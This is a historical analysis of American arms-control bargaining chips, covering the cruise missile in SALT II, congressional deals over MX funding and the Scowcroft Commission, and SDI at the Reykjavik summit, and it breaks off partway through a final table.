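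The cruise missile was small and accurate enough to have many possible uses, and each use won it supporters. Opponents of the expensive B-1 bomber liked the air-launched version, which older bombers could fire from outside Soviet defences. When President Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977, the air-launched missile became his main answer to the growing Soviet ICBM force. The navy wanted a version for attacking ships. Several European allies became interested in 1975, and the Pentagon began work on a ground-launched version in 1977. By the end of 1979, the Pentagon planned to build 3,400 air-launched missiles alone. Three years later, The Christian Science Monitor put planned purchases of all long-range types at more than 8,500.

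Some civilian leaders, though, wanted the missile themselves and were not just defending it on behalf of the armed services. Until January 1977 the air force was developing a version with a range of only 1,300 kilometres, although American negotiators had begun to protect the right to almost twice that range a year earlier. Schlesinger was a keener advocate than many officers. He saw a large role for cruise missiles with conventional warheads and did not want a treaty to rule it out. Kissinger was unimpressed. According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told colleagues that Schlesinger wanted the sea-launched missile to hit Murmansk if the Soviet Union invaded northern Norway, and said of the conventional warhead, "he can't destroy anything with that".

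Bargaining also helped entrench the cruise missile program. In December 1974 some officials tried to replace the air force's missile with an air-launched version of the navy's. The attempt failed mainly because the two weapons had to fit different launchers, but the Pentagon also decided that two visible programs would give it more to bargain with in SALT. Each program then had its own engineers and supporters.

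By early 1975 Washington knew that the cruise missile deeply worried the Soviet Union. In the model, the rival's fear raises R, what it would gain from the weapon's removal, and does not change K. In practice, an owner may reasonably conclude that a weapon its rival fears is worth keeping, and American analysts were soon arguing this. Robert Pfaltzgraff and Jacquelyn Davis, in a 1977 work quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2010), estimated that the missile would force Moscow to spend $10 billion to $15 billion on air defences, money it would otherwise probably spend on offensive weapons. A high cost of countermeasures should increase what a rival will concede for a weapon, but here it also gave the United States a reason to keep the missile.

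### The cruise missile in SALT II

The two sides agreed at Vladivostok to count long-range missiles carried by bombers toward a common ceiling of 2,400 missiles and aircraft. The Soviets understood this to include cruise missiles, while the Americans insisted that it covered only ballistic ones. Huisken agrees with the Soviet reading, because the air-launched cruise missile was the only long-range bomber missile the United States was developing. Soviet leaders also believed they had made a concession in exchange for the limit by dropping their demand for compensation for British and French nuclear weapons and for American aircraft in Europe.

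A treaty limiting MIRVed missiles needed a rule for which missiles to count, and Kissinger told President Ford that Moscow would accept no such rule without limits on cruise missiles, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*. In exchange for limiting cruise missiles, American officials wanted to restrict the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, but some came to think the cruise missile was worth far more.

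Kissinger came close to a deal in Moscow in January 1976. The Soviets offered to allow air-launched cruise missiles with ranges up to 2,500 kilometres if each aircraft carrying them counted as a MIRVed missile, and to lower the overall ceiling to about 2,200. In return, the United States would give up sea- and ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres, and the Backfire would stay outside the treaty. Huisken thinks Kissinger accepted roughly this package, subject to approval at home. The Pentagon and others in Washington objected strongly. Ford, who was facing a challenge from Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination, let the matter drop.

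Carter's negotiators hoped to trade limits on cruise missiles for deep cuts in the large Soviet ICBMs, the goal for which cruise missiles were most useful as a bargaining chip. Soviet leaders angrily rejected the proposal in March 1977, partly because the cuts fell mainly on land-based missiles, where the Soviet Union was strongest. Another reason was that the United States was asking for a new concession in return for limits that Soviet leaders thought they had already secured with earlier concessions at Vladivostok.

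The treaty that Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979 restricted the cruise missile less than the 1976 package would have. It set no range limit for the air-launched version, and the United States could arm 120 aircraft with it before having to give up any MIRVed missiles. A protocol banned deploying sea- and ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres, but only until the end of 1981, two years before the first ones were due in Europe. Some Americans worried that this temporary ban might become permanent. Time's *Kissinger’s testimony helps concentrate an emerging consensus* reported a proposal for the Senate to declare that the protocol would not be extended.

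The former SALT participant who wrote in the Monitor in 1982 was a little unfair to count the cruise missile among the bargaining chips that led only to "agreements to arm". American officials feared that the Soviet Union would eventually put 20 or more warheads on its largest missile, and they badly wanted to freeze the number each existing missile could carry. Moscow linked the freeze to a strict limit on cruise missiles per aircraft. It asked for an average of 20, the Americans wanted 35, and they settled on 28. The United States obtained the freeze by limiting its cruise missiles without giving them up, but that took more than four years, and the treaty never came into force. Only the ground-launched version was eventually traded away, in the INF Treaty.

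### Weapons in exchange for support

Laird's cruise missile was part of a larger bargain inside the government. After SALT I, he and the Joint Chiefs made their support for the agreements depend on a broad program of new strategic weapons, a condition Miller calls "fairly explicit". Laird's requests that summer included the new cruise missile and faster work on the Trident submarine missile. The OSD Historical Office reports that the Chiefs agreed to SALT on the understanding that research on new offensive systems would continue.

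Miller sees this as a general pattern. The Chiefs usually support a treaty once a president has signed it, because they protected their main interests while the government was working out its negotiating position. In 1963, President Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but he could not persuade the Chiefs and did not believe the Senate would approve a treaty without their support. He settled for a ban that allowed underground tests. Miller concludes that any agreement that survives this process will be modest, because a more ambitious one would have lost its supporters.

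Political scientists have since tried to explain why some presidents pay more than others. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), start from the fact that a president usually knows more than most senators about whether a rival will keep its word. In their model, a politician's satisfaction with a level of military spending is:

(1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of national resources that the country spends on its military, and f is the rival's share. The first part is what remains for everything else. The second part is the benefit of being strong relative to the rival. The politician gives this benefit a weight of g, which is higher for a hawk than for a dove.

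Suppose the country spends 15 per cent and its rival 10, and a treaty would reduce these to 10 and 5. If the rival cheats, it stays at 10. A dove with a g of 0.4 and a hawk with a g of 0.9 would rate the outcomes as follows:

| | No treaty | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| Hawk | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.35 |

A dove prefers the treaty even if the rival cheats, because he wanted to spend less anyway. Senators therefore learn nothing from his assurance that the rival can be trusted. A hawk would sign only if the rival were going to comply, so his support is evidence that it will.

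A dovish president can solve this problem by winning over a hawkish senator who understands the subject. She may want something in return, especially if she belongs to the other party. Suppose that defeating the president is worth 0.12 to her. Rejecting a good treaty then gives her 1.51, slightly more than the 1.50 she gets from approving it. If the president promises her a new weapon worth 0.02, she will support a good treaty but still oppose a bad one, which would give her only 1.37, so other senators can believe her even if they know about the promise. Kreps and her co-authors call this concession the ratification premium. It is usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover.

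Nixon had to make concessions at home to get SALT I approved. One comparison holds that he had no trouble, while Carter had to offer a great deal for SALT II, but it leaves out presidents' concessions to the Joint Chiefs, and Nixon had given them new weapons. He also had to accept a resolution by Senator Henry Jackson demanding equal limits in any later treaty, because opposing it and losing would have been more humiliating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger’s Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control*. Nixon even let Jackson choose the Joint Chiefs' representative on the SALT delegation. President Obama later agreed to a major modernization of the nuclear arsenal to get New START through the Senate.

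One defense of these concessions is that there would have been no treaties without them. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so 34 senators can block one, and few presidents would risk a vote if the Chiefs were opposed. Miller himself accepts that the domestic obstacles block bad agreements as well as good ones. If the ABM Treaty required a faster Trident program and a new cruise missile, many of its supporters would have accepted both.

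A concession made to win domestic support for one treaty can become an obstacle to the next. Laird wanted the cruise missile alongside SALT I in 1972, and by 1976 it was a main reason why Ford could not finish SALT II. Concessions also do not guarantee success. In late 1978 Carter proposed to raise military spending by 3 per cent after inflation, spend 45 per cent more on civil defence and begin full-scale development of the MX missile. Huisken noted that such offers might persuade even supporters of arms control that the treaty was not worth the concessions. The Joint Chiefs did support SALT II. According to Kreps and her co-authors, Carter was close to winning the Senate as well when a series of crises with the Soviet Union in 1979 raised the concessions needed beyond what he could offer.

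## Conditional funding: the MX missile and the Scowcroft Commission

Carter offered hawks the MX missile to win votes for SALT II. Under Reagan, moderates in Congress instead voted to fund MX, and in return the president changed his position in the strategic arms talks. Congress got much of what it asked Reagan for, but it is far less clear that MX led to any Soviet concessions.

### The search for a basing scheme

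The MX was a land-based missile of nearly 100 tons with ten warheads, each accurate enough to threaten a Soviet missile silo or command bunker. The Minuteman III could threaten only a small share of such targets. The Soviet Union had deployed more than 600 SS-18 and SS-19 ICBMs. It could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American ICBM silos with only part of its ICBM force, according to the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983).

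MX was meant to correct this imbalance, but the same Soviet missiles would threaten it too. Carter planned to move 200 missiles secretly among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. To be sure of destroying them, the Soviet Union would have had to hit every shelter, which would have used up most of its 5,000 or so ICBM warheads. The basing would have cost up to $20 billion, according to a U.S. Senate hearing on the 1981 budget, and local people objected to losing so much land. The Soviet Union might also have been able to add warheads as cheaply as the United States could add shelters.

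Reagan dropped that plan. On 22 November 1982 he proposed putting 100 missiles in 100 new, closely spaced silos near Cheyenne, Wyoming. He still thought the idea behind the shelters was sound but objected to its growing cost, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1983). Close spacing was supposed to exploit "fratricide", in which the explosion of one attacking warhead destroys those arriving just behind it. Nobody fully understood this effect, and the scheme also needed much stronger silos than anyone had yet built.

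On 7 December the House voted 245 to 176 to remove funding to produce the first missiles. The former SALT participant who wrote in The Christian Science Monitor that month reported that one member said after the vote that the bargaining-chip rationale was "the only decent argument the administration has". The former participant was not persuaded by it. He wrote that the Carter administration could have had a ban on new MIRVed land-based missiles in SALT II but had declined it. He doubted that Reagan would be any readier to trade MX once Congress had paid for it, and thought that refusing the money was the best way to get a ban.

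### The Scowcroft Commission's package

Congress asked for a new report on basing, and on 3 January 1983 Reagan appointed a bipartisan commission to help prepare it. The chairman was Brent Scowcroft, a retired air force general who had been President Ford's national security adviser. Kissinger, Laird, Schlesinger and Harold Brown, who had all dealt with earlier bargaining chips, served as senior counselors.

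The President's Commission on Strategic Forces reported in April and proposed three measures as a single package. The United States would put 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos. It would design a small single-warhead missile of about 15 tons, later known as Midgetman, which could enter service in the early 1990s. And it would seek treaties that limited warheads rather than launchers, because a limit on launchers encourages each side to put as many warheads as possible on each missile. Reagan's proposal in the START talks had this fault. It allowed 5,000 warheads on 850 missiles, so a country that switched entirely to single-warhead missiles could have kept only 850 warheads.

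The package would cost $19.9 billion over five years, $3 billion less than close spacing, but it left MX in silos that Soviet missiles could destroy. The Commission answered that the Soviet Union could not easily destroy the silos and the bombers in the same attack. Missiles from submarines near the American coast would reach the bomber bases long before ICBMs could reach the silos. If the Soviet Union launched both at once, the president would have more than 15 minutes after the first explosions to fire MX. If it held back the submarine missiles so that both arrived together, most of the bombers on alert would have time to take off.

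This was a reasonable defence of silo-based missiles in general, but MX carried ten warheads and the Minuteman III it replaced carried three, so MX was a more tempting target. The Commission itself wanted both sides to move toward lower-value targets.

A vulnerable missile with accurate warheads also looks like a first-strike weapon. The Commission replied that 100 MX missiles would not carry enough warheads to attack every Soviet ICBM silo. But at two warheads per silo, they could have attacked 500 of the 638 Soviet silos for SS-18s and SS-19s. Soviet planners therefore had some reason to want MX gone, as the first of the five conditions requires.

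Basing MX in silos weakened the military argument for it, so the bargaining argument mattered more. The Commission called it "illusory" to expect a satisfactory limit on Soviet ICBMs if the United States cancelled its only new one. It argued that cancelling MX would suggest a lack of will, because Washington had already spent over $5 billion on the missile and four presidents had stressed its importance. It also claimed that the ABM Treaty had come about only because the United States kept its ABM program going, a stronger claim than the record of those talks supports. A critique from Harvard's Belfer Center (1983) described the findings as a recipe for acquiring MX and nothing more.

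### Votes in exchange for a new negotiating position

Reagan endorsed the package on 19 April, but he needed votes from members of Congress who had doubts about MX. The most important in the House were three Democrats: Les Aspin of Wisconsin, Al Gore of Tennessee and Norm Dicks of Washington. In the Senate they were Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and two Republicans, William Cohen of Maine and Charles Percy of Illinois.

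According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the three senators wrote to Reagan on 29 April asking him to rewrite the START proposal along the Commission's lines, start work on the small missile immediately, and propose a "build-down". Under a build-down, each country would retire two nuclear warheads for every new one it deployed. Forty-three senators eventually cosponsored the idea, according to a paper in the Reagan Library.

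In his reply of 12 May (Reagan Library, 1983), Reagan promised to review the START proposal and give the small missile high priority, and he accepted build-down in principle. He made the same promises to House members in a letter that did not mention build-down. In both letters he asked for prompt approval of MX funding. Within two weeks, both chambers had released funds for flight tests and work on basing.

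Under the senators' build-down proposal, a country would have had to retire two old warheads for each new one it deployed. If a country with 8,800 missile warheads deployed 30 MX missiles in a year, it would add 300 warheads and retire 600 old ones, leaving it with 8,500. If it deployed nothing new, it wouldn't have to retire anything. That was a weakness from the American point of view, because the Soviet Union had newer missiles and could put off replacing them.

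To solve this, the administration added a second rule. Each side would also have to cut its total by 440 warheads a year, about 5 per cent of the starting figure, until it reached 5,000. Each year it would follow whichever rule left it with fewer warheads. In the example, the second rule requires a total of 8,360, so the country has to retire 740 old warheads when it adds 300 new ones. The two-for-one rule would require a larger reduction only if the country added more than 440 warheads in a year, the number carried by 44 MX missiles. Congress never funded more than 21 MX missiles in a year, so MX alone would not have made the senators' two-for-one rule the stricter of the two.

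The starting figure was also higher than the number of warheads actually deployed. The United States had 7,300 missile warheads deployed and the Soviet Union 7,900, but the SALT rules counted each missile as carrying the largest number of warheads ever tested on it, which brought both totals to about 8,800. The United States could therefore have cut its counted total by 3,800, from 8,800 to 5,000, by retiring about 2,300 real warheads. The administration defended this method as easier to verify, and it would have put both sides on the same schedule.

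Those figures come from an interagency paper that Reagan received in September 1983, attached to Clark's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. The paper describes build-down as the "quid pro quo" that members of Congress wanted for supporting the president's weapons, and says that Reagan would have to propose some version of it to protect the defence budget. It also says that the existing START position needed no fundamental change, that Moscow would probably object that build-down left out bomber weapons, and that there was no known internal pressure on Soviet leaders to negotiate seriously.

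At the end of that month, Jonathan Howe's *Information Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State* described plans to refer build-down to a working group within the talks. The National Security Council staff had wanted to appear to be implementing the idea immediately while protecting the main American proposals from it. Officials also discussed how to get a commitment from the six members of Congress in return, chiefly "sustained support for MX". Edward Rowny, the chief negotiator, was extremely upset about the working group because he feared the Soviet side would use it to avoid discussing anything else.

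Reagan announced the build-down proposal in early October. The Soviet delegation suspended START two months later, after the first American missiles arrived in Europe, so nobody found out whether build-down would have been a useful basis for a treaty.

### The votes of 1983–1985

Congress did not pay for MX all at once. It voted on the missile several times a year, usually with small majorities in the House:

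| Date | Chamber | Question | For MX | Against MX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1982 | House | Money for the first missiles | 176 | 245 |
| May 1983 | House | Release of $625 million for tests and basing work | 239 | 186 |
| May 1983 | Senate | The same release | 59 | 39 |
| July 1983 | House | Authorizing production | 220 | 207 |
| July 1983 | Senate | Authorizing production | 58 | 41 |
| November 1983 | House | Appropriating the production money | 217 | 208 |
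| May 1984 | House | Keeping production money for 1985 | 218 | 212 |
| June 1984 | Senate | Setting aside a proposal to halt production | 49 | 48 |
| March 1985 | Senate | Release of $1.5 billion for 21 missiles (two votes) | 55, 55 | 45, 45 |
| March 1985 | House | The same release (two votes) | 219, 217 | 213, 210 |

The total of 49 in June 1984 includes Vice President George Bush, who broke a tie.

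Reagan's majority in the House for the MX fell from 53 votes in May 1983 to 13 in July and 9 in November. This put the moderates in a strong position, because a few of them could defeat the missile by changing sides. They could also hold Reagan to his promises by voting on a few missiles at a time, much as Schelling's two donors protect themselves by taking turns making small contributions. But Congress could check only what the administration proposed to the Soviet Union, and had no good way to tell how hard the administration was trying to reach an agreement.

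In May 1984, with START suspended, Aspin persuaded the House to approve 15 missiles but freeze the money until April 1985. The administration could then spend it only if the Soviet Union was still unwilling to negotiate in good faith. Like NATO's dual-track decision, this set a deadline and stated a concession, although the concession was very small. Moscow could have stopped production for a time by returning to negotiations.

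The final compromise that autumn removed this link. Congress set aside $1.5 billion for 21 missiles and required each chamber to vote twice more, in the spring of 1985, before the Pentagon could spend it. By then the Soviet Union had agreed to return, and the new talks opened in Geneva on 12 March, a week before the Senate voted. The administration cited the Soviet return as a reason to release the money, though under Aspin's plan that return would have been a reason to withhold it.

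In *MX Will Give Us Strength in Arms-Control Talks*, Representative William Dickinson credited Reagan's weapons programs with bringing the Soviets back to the talks and argued for approving the MX funds. Max Kampelman, a Democrat and the new head of the American delegation, flew home from Geneva to lobby House members on the eve of their first vote. He could tell them that a defeat would weaken his position at the start of the talks. The House approved the money by margins of six votes and then seven, so his visit may have decided the outcome.

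Two months later the Senate voted 78 to 20 for a limit of 50 missiles in existing silos. The House wanted 40, but the final law set the limit at 50 until the administration found a basing scheme Congress would accept. Carter had planned 200 missiles and Reagan 100. Zwart (2012) attributes the reductions to arms control, competition for money and rivalry among the armed services, as well as the struggle with Congress. The United States had given up half of Reagan's planned force and received no Soviet concession in return.

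*The Limits of Control* (1983), a Heritage Foundation paper by conservative critics, had warned that linking money for MX to American flexibility would give Moscow a veto over the missile and little incentive to negotiate. The interagency paper offers some support for this, noting that Soviet officials were following the debate closely and might show interest in build-down simply to encourage its advocates in Congress. But the critics were comparing conditional funding with reliable funding, which was not available. After the vote of December 1982, the likely alternative was no MX at all. The conditions probably made the missile more believable to Moscow than it would otherwise have been, though much less believable than a program with a secure majority.

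Congress changed American policy. The administration relaxed the limit of 850 missiles, began work on Midgetman and adopted a form of build-down, and it might have done none of these without the votes on MX. The moderates could not secure Soviet agreement, and the administration conceded little by making the arms control proposals they won from it, because it did not expect Moscow to accept them. Their most lasting achievement was the cap of 50 MX missiles, which they imposed by limiting funding directly.

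### Whether the administration would have traded MX

In November 1982, administration officials called MX a bargaining chip, and members of Congress asked whether the government really meant to build it, The Press reported in *MX an N-bargaining chip?* (1982). In his letter to the senators in May 1983, Reagan said only that arms agreements would influence the number of missiles.

In June Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviet Union would have to give up its medium and heavy missiles for the United States to cancel MX altogether, according to a news report kept by the Reagan Library. The Soviet Union would have been trading several hundred deployed missiles, the core of its ICBM force, for 100 that the United States had not yet built. Cohen called the idea impractical.

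Reagan was a little more encouraging in a radio address on 16 July, four days before the House voted on production. He said that MX gave the United States "leverage in Geneva" and that the planned number "could certainly be adjusted downward" after deep reductions, according to the Reagan Library's text. He also cited Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet physicist and dissident, who had written that talks on land-based missiles might be easier if the United States had MX, even if only potentially. Sakharov understood nuclear weapons well, but he was in internal exile and had no part in Soviet decisions. The official Soviet response was hostile. The Press' *Moscow plans matcher for MX* (1983) reported that a commentator for the news agency Novosti had called MX an instrument of blackmail and said that Moscow would build a counterpart.

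Woolf writes that there is no evidence that the administration planned to cancel MX, and that the missile "never really served as a bargaining chip". Taken together, however, the statements suggest that Reagan was willing to trade some of the 100 missiles, much as NATO was willing in 1979 to trade some of its 572. He would apparently have given up all of them only for a concession that nobody expected Moscow to make. The administration used the phrase "bargaining chip" freely with Congress, but it did not offer Moscow a realistic exchange for the whole program.

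### MX in START I and START II

MX was part of a large strategic buildup. Reagan revived the B-1 bomber that Carter had cancelled and continued to develop Trident submarines and their accurate new missile, the D-5. Annual defence spending reached $426 billion in 1986. The administration told Congress that these programs would help it negotiate reductions, and it also had the Strategic Defense Initiative to bargain with.

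The START I treaty of 1991 achieved one of the main American aims by limiting each side to 1,540 warheads on heavy ICBMs, which halved the number on Soviet SS-18s. It allowed the United States to keep all 50 MX missiles, which had been in service since 1988.

Cooper thinks MX and Midgetman put pressure on Moscow to accept limits, as the missiles in Europe had. The Soviet Union was ahead in heavy and mobile ICBMs, and it would lose that lead to the American programs unless it agreed to limits on these weapons. The chief American negotiator in START told Cooper that his Soviet counterpart had privately admitted to economic worries, which would have made an arms race with the United States less attractive. As further evidence, Cooper says the treaty led Washington to curtail MX production, cancel a plan to put MX missiles on trains, and cancel Midgetman.

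The dates do not fit this very well. Congress had limited MX deployment to 50 missiles six years before the treaty, because it objected to basing them in silos. President George H. W. Bush cancelled the rail plan and Midgetman within six months of signing START I, but the treaty did not require him to, and the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time. Woolf adds that the new American weapons may have delayed START, since the negotiators spent much of the last few years working out how to limit and count them. The buildup as a whole may still have made Soviet leaders more willing to reduce the SS-18 force, but nothing in the terms of START I suggests that they made a concession to get rid of MX.

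The START II treaty of 1993 comes much closer to a trade. Its ban on MIRVed ICBMs would have required the United States to give up its 50 MX missiles and Russia its remaining SS-18s. This was similar to the exchange that Adelman had described and Cohen had thought impractical, but both sides' valuations had changed since then. The Pentagon worried less about a first strike and had lost interest in a missile it could not base safely, and Russia could not afford to maintain its forces at the level START I allowed. Woolf accepts that Washington traded MX away here, but points out that nobody could have foreseen this in 1983.

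The exchange never took place, because START II never entered into force. The United States retired its last MX in September 2005 anyway, while Russia kept its SS-18s and developed a new heavy missile to replace them.

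## Leverage from a weapon its owner will not sell: the Strategic Defense Initiative

The Reagan administration set terms for giving up the MX missile that nobody expected Moscow to accept. Reagan set no terms for giving up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the administration's research program on missile defence. Moscow eventually agreed to deep cuts in its nuclear weapons without getting any limits on SDI in return. If SDI helped bring about those cuts, it did not do so as a bargaining chip.

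### The proposal and the program

Reagan announced the idea for the Strategic Defense Initiative on television on 23 March 1983. He wanted the United States to be able to destroy ballistic missiles before they reached its territory, instead of relying on the threat of retaliation. The program formally began the following January. Critics called it Star Wars because some of its weapons would be in space. Lasers and other "directed-energy" weapons would attack Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning, before they could release their warheads. Supporters also hoped for simpler ground-based interceptors that could be ready sooner to protect airfields and command posts, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Why SDI Is No Bargaining Chip* (1985).

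SDI was a collection of research projects, and it never produced the defence that Reagan described. In 1987 Paul Nitze, then the State Department's senior arms control adviser, saw no persuasive evidence that the United States could begin to deploy a worthwhile system by 1994. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig, 2017) reports that a Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had concluded that even prototypes of directed-energy weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

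Congress provided roughly $1.4 billion for fiscal 1985, $2.8 billion for 1986, $3.2 billion for 1987, about $3.6 billion a year from 1988 through 1990, and $2.9 billion for 1991. During Reagan's presidency these sums were well below his requests, but they were large enough for Moscow to expect the research to continue.

### Three American views of SDI

Nitze wanted to use SDI to get an agreement. At the end of 1984 he drafted a "strategic concept" that called for radical cuts in nuclear weapons over ten years, a gradual move toward defences, and the eventual elimination of all nuclear arms. He accepted that a lasting treaty on offensive weapons might require the United States to scale back SDI, according to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*.

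In February 1985 Nitze also set three tests for any defence. It had to work, survive an attack on itself, and cost less to expand than the additional Soviet missiles needed to overcome it. The last test matters for bargaining because, if stopping one more warhead costs more than building one, the rival can overwhelm the defence and has little reason to make concessions to have it removed. Some of SDI's strongest supporters thought he had designed the tests to kill the program.

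Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, had helped prepare the 1983 speech. He later described SDI as something he had meant to trade for large cuts in Soviet missiles, a more direct exchange than Nitze's gradual transition. Yet in October 1985 he suggested on television that the administration would adopt a "broad interpretation" of the ABM Treaty, under which the ban on testing space-based defences did not cover technologies such as lasers that were unknown in 1972. After protests in Congress, Reagan decided that the broad interpretation was legally correct but that the United States would keep to the traditional one for the time being.

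The broad interpretation came from the office of Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who had hired a lawyer to re-examine the treaty. Weinberger and his assistant secretary, Richard Perle, opposed any trade and suspected Nitze of planning one. The Heritage Foundation paper made their case that October. Moscow was hinting that it might cut its forces by half, but the paper argued that halving its 9,500 long-range warheads would still leave enough to threaten American missiles and command posts. It also argued that nobody could verify a ban on research, because satellites cannot see into laboratories, and that a ban on testing would leave so much uncertainty about the technology that Congress would hesitate to pay for deployment.

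The paper concluded that no conceivable Soviet offer would justify giving up SDI, and that Washington should use it as a "lever" instead of a bargaining chip. This makes sense if defences make missiles less valuable, because Moscow might then agree to reduce its missiles without a concession in return. But the argument depends on Nitze's third test, because if missiles remain cheaper than defences, Moscow can respond by building more missiles.

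Reagan did not want to trade SDI either, but for a different reason. He saw it as a way to make nuclear disarmament safe, since a defence would protect everyone if some country later cheated or a "madman" acquired missiles. In July 1986 he wrote to Gorbachev offering to share the benefits of a successful defence if both countries eliminated their ballistic missiles. The offer was sincere, but it was hard for Moscow to rely on, because accepting it meant trusting Reagan's successors to hand over some of the most advanced military technology in the world.

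### Reykjavik, 11–12 October 1986

Gorbachev proposed the meeting in Iceland, and Washington expected little from it. In its briefing book, the State Department assumed that the best likely result was a limit on ballistic missile warheads between the American proposal of 5,500 and the Soviet proposal of 6,400 (National Security Archive, 2006).

On the Saturday, Gorbachev instead offered to halve all long-range nuclear forces, including the heavy SS-18 missiles that worried Washington most. He would also remove all Soviet medium-range missiles from Europe if the United States removed its own, and leave British and French weapons out of the count. In return, he wanted both sides to promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and to confine work on space-based defences to the laboratory. Nitze called it "the best Soviet proposal we have received in twenty-five years".

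That afternoon Gorbachev handed Reagan a sheet listing both sides' forces and suggested cutting everything on it in half, according to the American notes published by the Office of the Historian. Reagan called the idea interesting but worried that equal percentage cuts would leave the Soviet Union ahead. When Reagan repeated his offer to share SDI, Gorbachev replied that he could not take it seriously, because the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union milk factories. He also said SDI was not a military concern for him and that the Soviet response would be "asymmetrical", meaning that Moscow would not build a similar system. He said his problem was explaining to his people and allies why he was reducing missiles while the ABM Treaty was being destroyed.

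Nitze and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, negotiated through the night. At 3 a.m., after consulting Gorbachev, Akhromeyev accepted that the cuts must end in equal ceilings, which met Reagan's objection. They also agreed to count a bomber carrying only gravity bombs and short-range missiles as one warhead, however many weapons it carried. This favoured the United States, which relied more on bombers.

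On Sunday morning Gorbachev accepted a limit of 100 medium-range warheads in Soviet Asia and asked when the United States would start making concessions. He insisted that his proposals were a package. Reagan answered that he could not retreat from his pledge to the American people on SDI, according to the American record of the session, published by the National Security Archive. They nearly ended the summit there, but agreed to meet again in the afternoon.

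By the end of the afternoon their texts were close on everything except defences and the second stage of the cuts:

| | Soviet text | Final American text |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the ABM Treaty | Not for ten years | Not for ten years |
| Work on defences during that time | Tests of space-based parts only in laboratories | Research, development and testing that the treaty permits |
| By the end of 1991 | Halve long-range offensive arms | Halve long-range offensive arms |
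| By the end of 1996 | Eliminate the rest | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles |
| After ten years | Negotiate a solution acceptable to both | Either side may deploy defences unless they agree otherwise |

Eliminating only ballistic missiles would have preserved the American advantage in bombers and cruise missiles. This might have been a serious obstacle, but Reagan said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev agreed.

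They could not agree on the word "laboratory". The American text allowed whatever the treaty permitted, and the two governments disagreed about what it permitted. Gorbachev feared that the United States would spend the ten years testing weapons in space and then deploy them once the Soviet Union had given up its missiles. Reagan asked why anyone would object to a defence against missiles that no longer existed, but without missiles there would also be no need for a defence. Gorbachev's stronger point was that in the years in between, when each side had fewer missiles, even an imperfect defence might stop much of a weakened retaliation.

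Both men also cited political pressure at home. Reagan said right-wing critics were already "kicking his brains out" and asked Gorbachev to give way as a personal favour. Gorbachev said people in Moscow would call him a dummy if he agreed. He offered to sign within two minutes if Reagan would accept a ban on testing in space. Reagan refused, and they left, according to the National Security Archive's copy of the American record of the last meeting. Each leader had bound himself to a limit the other could not accept. Schelling thought a bargain could fail this way even when both sides wanted it.

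Reagan had accepted the ten years that Gorbachev wanted, and both texts would have delayed deployment until 1996, but he would not give up the right to test. The delay might have harmed the program little, because the technology was so far from deployment. Restricting tests could have hurt it much more, since engineers would eventually have had to try their devices outside a laboratory.

The gap soon narrowed. On 30 October the Politburo discussed a position that would allow testing on the ground and in the air but not in space. This was close to the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, which the United States was still observing, so Moscow was now asking it to promise to continue roughly what it was already doing. But when Foreign Minister Shevardnadze raised the matter with Shultz in Vienna in November, Shultz would not discuss what the treaty allowed.

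Even if the leaders had agreed in Iceland, Reagan might not have been able to deliver his side of the bargain. The Joint Chiefs warned that eliminating ballistic missiles would require much more spending on conventional forces. According to the National Security Archive, American visitors to Moscow early in 1987, including Henry Kissinger, said that Congress would never have ratified such an agreement.

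### Why Gorbachev separated the medium-range missiles

In February 1986 Gorbachev told Senator Edward Kennedy that the two countries could reach an agreement on medium-range missiles separate from SDI, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. He tied the two issues together again at Reykjavik, where the much larger cuts under discussion gave him more reason to want guarantees about defences. Two days after the summit he told the Politburo to insist on "only the package", according to notes published by the National Security Archive.

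Gorbachev abandoned the package four months later. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, describes two groups in Moscow, one that saw missiles as the most promising subject for agreement and another that concentrated on SDI. The package had produced nothing for either group. The American visitors and Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev both recommended negotiating each issue separately.

At the Politburo meeting on 26 February 1987, Gorbachev argued that Reagan wanted to secure SDI's political future before leaving office while appearing to seek an agreement. He warned that if Moscow merely rebuked Reagan, Washington would blame the Soviet side for the deadlock and gain time to develop SDI. Gorbachev thought untying the package would make the greatest impression on world opinion, according to the National Security Archive's copy of the notes. On 28 February, Soviet diplomats in Geneva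 gave the American delegation a proposal for a separate agreement on medium-range missiles in Europe. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* contains the text of the proposal.

Gorbachev also considered removing the missiles worthwhile in itself. He later told The Moscow Times (2012) that the Soviet leadership had come to regard the deployment of medium-range missiles in Europe as a mistake. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton describe the resulting treaty as all that Moscow could salvage from its proposal to abolish nuclear weapons.

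Moscow did not stop caring about SDI. In October 1987 disagreement over it was still delaying a summit, even though a medium-range treaty was nearly complete, as the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Sticking Point Delays U.S.-Soviet Summit* reported. For long-range weapons the link lasted until 1989, but the Soviet conditions became steadily weaker, as Cameron's *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) documents:

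| Date | Soviet condition for cutting long-range weapons |
|---|---|
| Early 1985 | A complete ban on space weapons |
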